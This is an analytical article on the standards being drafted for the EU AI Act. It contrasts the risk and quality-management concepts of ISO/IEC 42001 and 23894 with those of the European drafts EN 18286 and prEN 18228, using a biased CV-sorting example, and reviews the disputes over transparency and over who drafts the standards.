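The European Commission explained its decision on ISO/IEC 42001 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission said it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the management system. JTC 21 had already ruled out harmonisation in its project list in August 2024, so the Commission had probably reached this view by then.

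JTC 21 could perhaps have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 with an Annex Z stating that the Act's definitions prevail. The request allows such a statement if a definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, but a definition of risk that includes unexpected benefits arguably contradicts the Act. The annex also could not have supplied missing requirements, such as the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to authorities.

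JTC 21 had further trouble with the Commission even when it wrote its own texts. In February 2025, about a dozen officials, including some from the JRC, reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. Working Group 1 has since drafted a technical report on how the standards relate to each other, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

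The Commission's checklist for these reviews is also poorly suited to a quality management standard. One criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, but Article 17 is largely about how the company organises itself.

### How the European and international texts differ

The comparison below uses the enquiry drafts of the two European texts, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

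| | ISO/IEC 23894 | prEN 18228 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk | AI risk | AI management | Quality management |
| Whose risk | The organisation's, including effects on others that matter to its objectives | People's: health, safety and fundamental rights | The organisation's, with a separate assessment of the impact on people and society | People's, plus the risk that the quality system does not work |
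| What counts as risk | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Probability and severity of harm | Effect of uncertainty, good or bad | Probability and severity of harm |
| Force | Guidance | Requirements and some guidance | Requirements | Requirements and some guidance |
| Object | An organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | Each AI system, throughout its life | The management system of an organisation that provides or uses AI | A provider's quality system and the AI systems it covers |

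The scope of prEN 18228 excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company pursues its own objectives for AI responsibly, whereas in the draft of EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act. A note in the draft contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality includes customers' expectations. A CV-sorting program that satisfies recruiters but breaks the Act would therefore have poor quality under the draft's definition.

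The scope of EN 18286 changed after the enquiry. The October 2025 draft covered the "improvement" of a quality system and applied to providers of AI systems in general. By June 2026, the scope listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue no longer included improvement and applied primarily to providers of high-risk systems. Other clauses may have changed too.

### A biased hiring system under both risk standards

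Suppose the maker of the CV-sorting software trained it on past hiring decisions in which employers favoured younger people. In a test with equally qualified applicants, the software shortlists 30% of those under 50 and 18% of those aged 50 or over.

Under ISO/IEC 23894, the company starts from its own objectives, which can include fairness, and should consider how its software affects society. It might estimate a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing €2 million, an expected loss of €100,000. ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 relies, allows the company to remove the source of a risk, share the risk through insurance, or accept it. If retraining the software costs €150,000 and insurance costs €30,000, the company may well choose insurance. It could reasonably say it had followed the guidance, although older applicants would be no better off. A company that put fairness first would retrain the software,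 but the guidance does not require this.

Under prEN 18228, the company would work roughly as follows:

1. Top management sets a policy, and the company sets objective criteria for acceptable risk. It might decide that shortlisting rates for equally qualified applicants may differ by at most three percentage points between age groups.
2. The company describes the intended purpose, which is to rank CVs for a recruiter to read. It also considers foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below the top 30 unread.
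3. It traces how harm could occur. The hazard might be the age bias the software learned from the training data. In one scenario, a 58-year-old's application ranks so low that nobody reads it. The harm is discrimination and a lost chance of a job.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm and compares the result with its criteria. The gap of 12 points is four times the limit. Rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, so the harm is also hard to put right.
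5. It reduces the risk, starting with the design, as Article 9 requires. Here that means retraining the software. Warnings and instructions for recruiters come later.
6. It tests the software again. If the rates are now 28% and 26%, the gap is within the limit. The company then evaluates the overall remaining risk, records its work in a "risk management file" and keeps collecting information after the software is on sale.

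Insurance does not reduce the risk, because it changes neither the probability nor the severity of the harm to applicants. prEN 18228 does not set acceptable risk levels, so a competitor could choose a limit of eight points. Its annexes discuss how to set criteria for fundamental rights and what evidence supports them. An authority that found eight points too generous would have to dispute the competitor's reasons for it.

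### What the European texts borrow

Working Group 2 took much of prEN 18228 from international standards, mostly ones from outside SC 42. The draft's definition of risk management comes from an ISO/IEC guide on safety in medical device standards. The term "risk management file" comes from EN ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. Other terms come from ISO standards on quality and software testing, while terms such as "provider" come from the Act.

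The introduction to prEN 18228 describes the approach as "product-safety-focused risk management". In effect, the group chose the international tradition of product safety over that of ISO 31000, which deals with risks to an organisation's objectives. Makers of medical devices, for example, have long had to analyse how a product could injure a patient, which is closer to Article 9. prEN 18228 covers ISO 31000 only in an informative annex, so a provider does not have to apply it.

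A normative reference makes another document's content part of a standard's requirements. prEN 18228 has only one, to prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft of EN 18286 has none, so a provider could follow it without buying an ISO standard.

EN 18286 is closer to SC 42's work. The draft takes terms such as "machine learning model" from SC 42's vocabulary standard. Notes identify the clauses that the group adapted from ISO/IEC 42001, including those on the duties of top management, the quality policy and the quality objectives. The clause on documenting failures and corrections is identical to the one in ISO/IEC 42001.

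Annex D maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, mostly matching whole clauses. It shows no counterpart for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for clause 9, which covers suppliers, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The mapping understates the overlap, because clause 9 contains the passage on corrections that is identical in both documents.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could therefore reuse its document control, staff training records and procedure for correcting failures. It would have to add, among other things, a compliance strategy and a process for reporting serious incidents. Under the draft, the company would have 2 days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

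### EN 18286 is cited, while prEN 18228 is still a draft

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the quality standard at the end of July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

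The citation does not fully settle whether a quality management standard can give a presumption of conformity. Under Annex ZA of the draft, its version of Annex Z, the standard gives a presumption for the "essential requirements" it covers. But the draft limits these to Section 2 of Chapter III of the Act, which does not include Article 17. On a strict reading, the presumption would cover little more than a sentence in Article 11 on technical documentation. The Commission would have had little reason to cite the standard only for that, so it presumably expects the presumption to cover Article 17 too.

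EN 18286 also depends on the unfinished risk standard, prEN 18228. In the draft's Annex ZA, the item on risk management counts as covered only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. Until the Commission cites prEN 18228, a company that follows EN 18286 has to justify its own method of managing risk.

Working Group 2 sent prEN 18228 to enquiry in May 2026, seven months after the date on the EN 18286 enquiry draft. The German project began in April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, and the register still listed only drafts in early November 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission will probably have to extend or renew it if the group needs longer. Providers still have some time, since the first high-risk obligations do not apply until December 2027.

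### How much of the work is European

| Document | Origin | Pages | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 23894 | SC 42 | 34 | No presumption of conformity |
| EN ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | 62 | No presumption of conformity |
| Technical report on conformity assessment | JTC 21 | 50 | Background information |
| EN 18286 | JTC 21 | 56 (draft) | Harmonised standard, cited in October 2026 |
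| prEN 18228 | JTC 21 | 71 (draft) | Intended as a harmonised standard |

Three of the five documents are European, and they make up 177 of the 273 pages (65%). Page counts are a crude measure, since EN 18286 contains passages adapted from ISO/IEC 42001. The legal division is clearer, because both of the group's standards for the Act are European.

The pattern is similar across JTC 21. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 names ten other standards planned for the Act. Nine of the 11, counting EN 18286 itself, are European. The other two, on logging and on evaluating language-processing systems, carry the ISO/IEC prefix. The European share is therefore 82%, somewhat higher than the 71.5% of CEN's harmonised standards that have no relation to an ISO text.

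Outside its work for the AI Act, JTC 21 mostly adopts international standards. It had adopted five full standards by May 2025 and added ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026. Including these six lowers the European share to nine of 17, or about half. This count excludes technical reports and any other adoptions since May 2025.

### The dispute over who should write the standards

ISO and CEN favour a single text in principle, because identical standards are the highest goal of the Vienna Agreement. A company that sells hiring software in both Germany and Japan would then need only one management system. But the Commission's objection to using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 seems sound, because the standard lets a company weigh harm to people against its own objectives. The Commission gave its reasons in only one sentence of its reply to the Ombudsman, so it is hard to tell how much of the standard it considered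 usable.

Trade rules also favour international texts. Under a code in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, standards bodies should base their standards on relevant international ones. The code makes an exception for international standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate, for example because they protect people too little. A defence of the decision to write EN 18286 and prEN 18228 would probably rely on this exception. The case is stronger for prEN 18228, because ISO/IEC 23894 contains no requirements.

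Another argument for a single text is that companies could avoid being audited twice. The draft of EN 18286 partly addresses this by letting providers build its requirements into an existing quality system. The maker of the CV-sorting software may not face a second outside audit at all, because under Article 43 of the Act, providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance. It still has to keep track of two standards, which may diverge as SC 42 and JTC 21 revise them. Double auditing is a more serious problem for products such as medical devices, which outside bodies often have to assess under other EU laws.

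Supporters of European drafting can point to the influence it gives European interest groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, convenes Working Group 2. The consumer association ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and expects it to strengthen consumer safeguards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, doubts that drafting standards in Europe puts them under public control. It argues that a few large companies dominate the work and that "Big Tech" is overrepresented. The American standards body has no vote, but American companies can still take part in the drafting by sending experts through European national bodies.

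The Commission cites a 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But it has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore cannot check either claim. Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained about missing minutes and participant lists in questions that the Commission answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025).

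In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press these bodies to be more open, and suggested how. Two days later her office published a notice titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

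Public access depends partly on a standard's legal status. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that view, the ruling has applied to EN 18286 since October 2026, but it does not yet apply to prEN 18228 or to the minutes of the meetings where Working Group 2 drafted the two texts.
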